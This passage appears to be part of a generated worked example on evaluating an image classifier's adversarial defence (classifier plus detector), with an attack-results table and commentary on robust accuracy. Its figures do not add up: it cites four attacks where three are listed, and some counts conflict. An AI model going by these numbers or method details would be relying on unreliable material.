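| Targeted attack on the classifier and detector | 250 | 230 |
| Gradient-free attack on the whole system | 12 | 5 |
| Feature matching on the survivors | 15 | 15 |

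If the output attacks fooled the classifier on 400 images, the detector stopped 370 of them. This is a sign that the attacks left out part of the defence, and the evaluator would have found the detector from it even without a list of the defence's parts. The gradient-free attack's five new successes amount to half a percentage point, which is above RobustBench's threshold for a warning. The evaluator should check on those five images whether the targeted attack needs more steps or a smoother gradient.

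The evaluator would use LAFEAT's auxiliary classifier after that, if at all. A gain of a tenth of a point would be one image here. All four attacks fail on 570 images, so the evaluator reports a robust accuracy of at most 57.0%, along with the share of ordinary images that the detector rejects. Attacks on the classifier's output alone would have given 82.0%.
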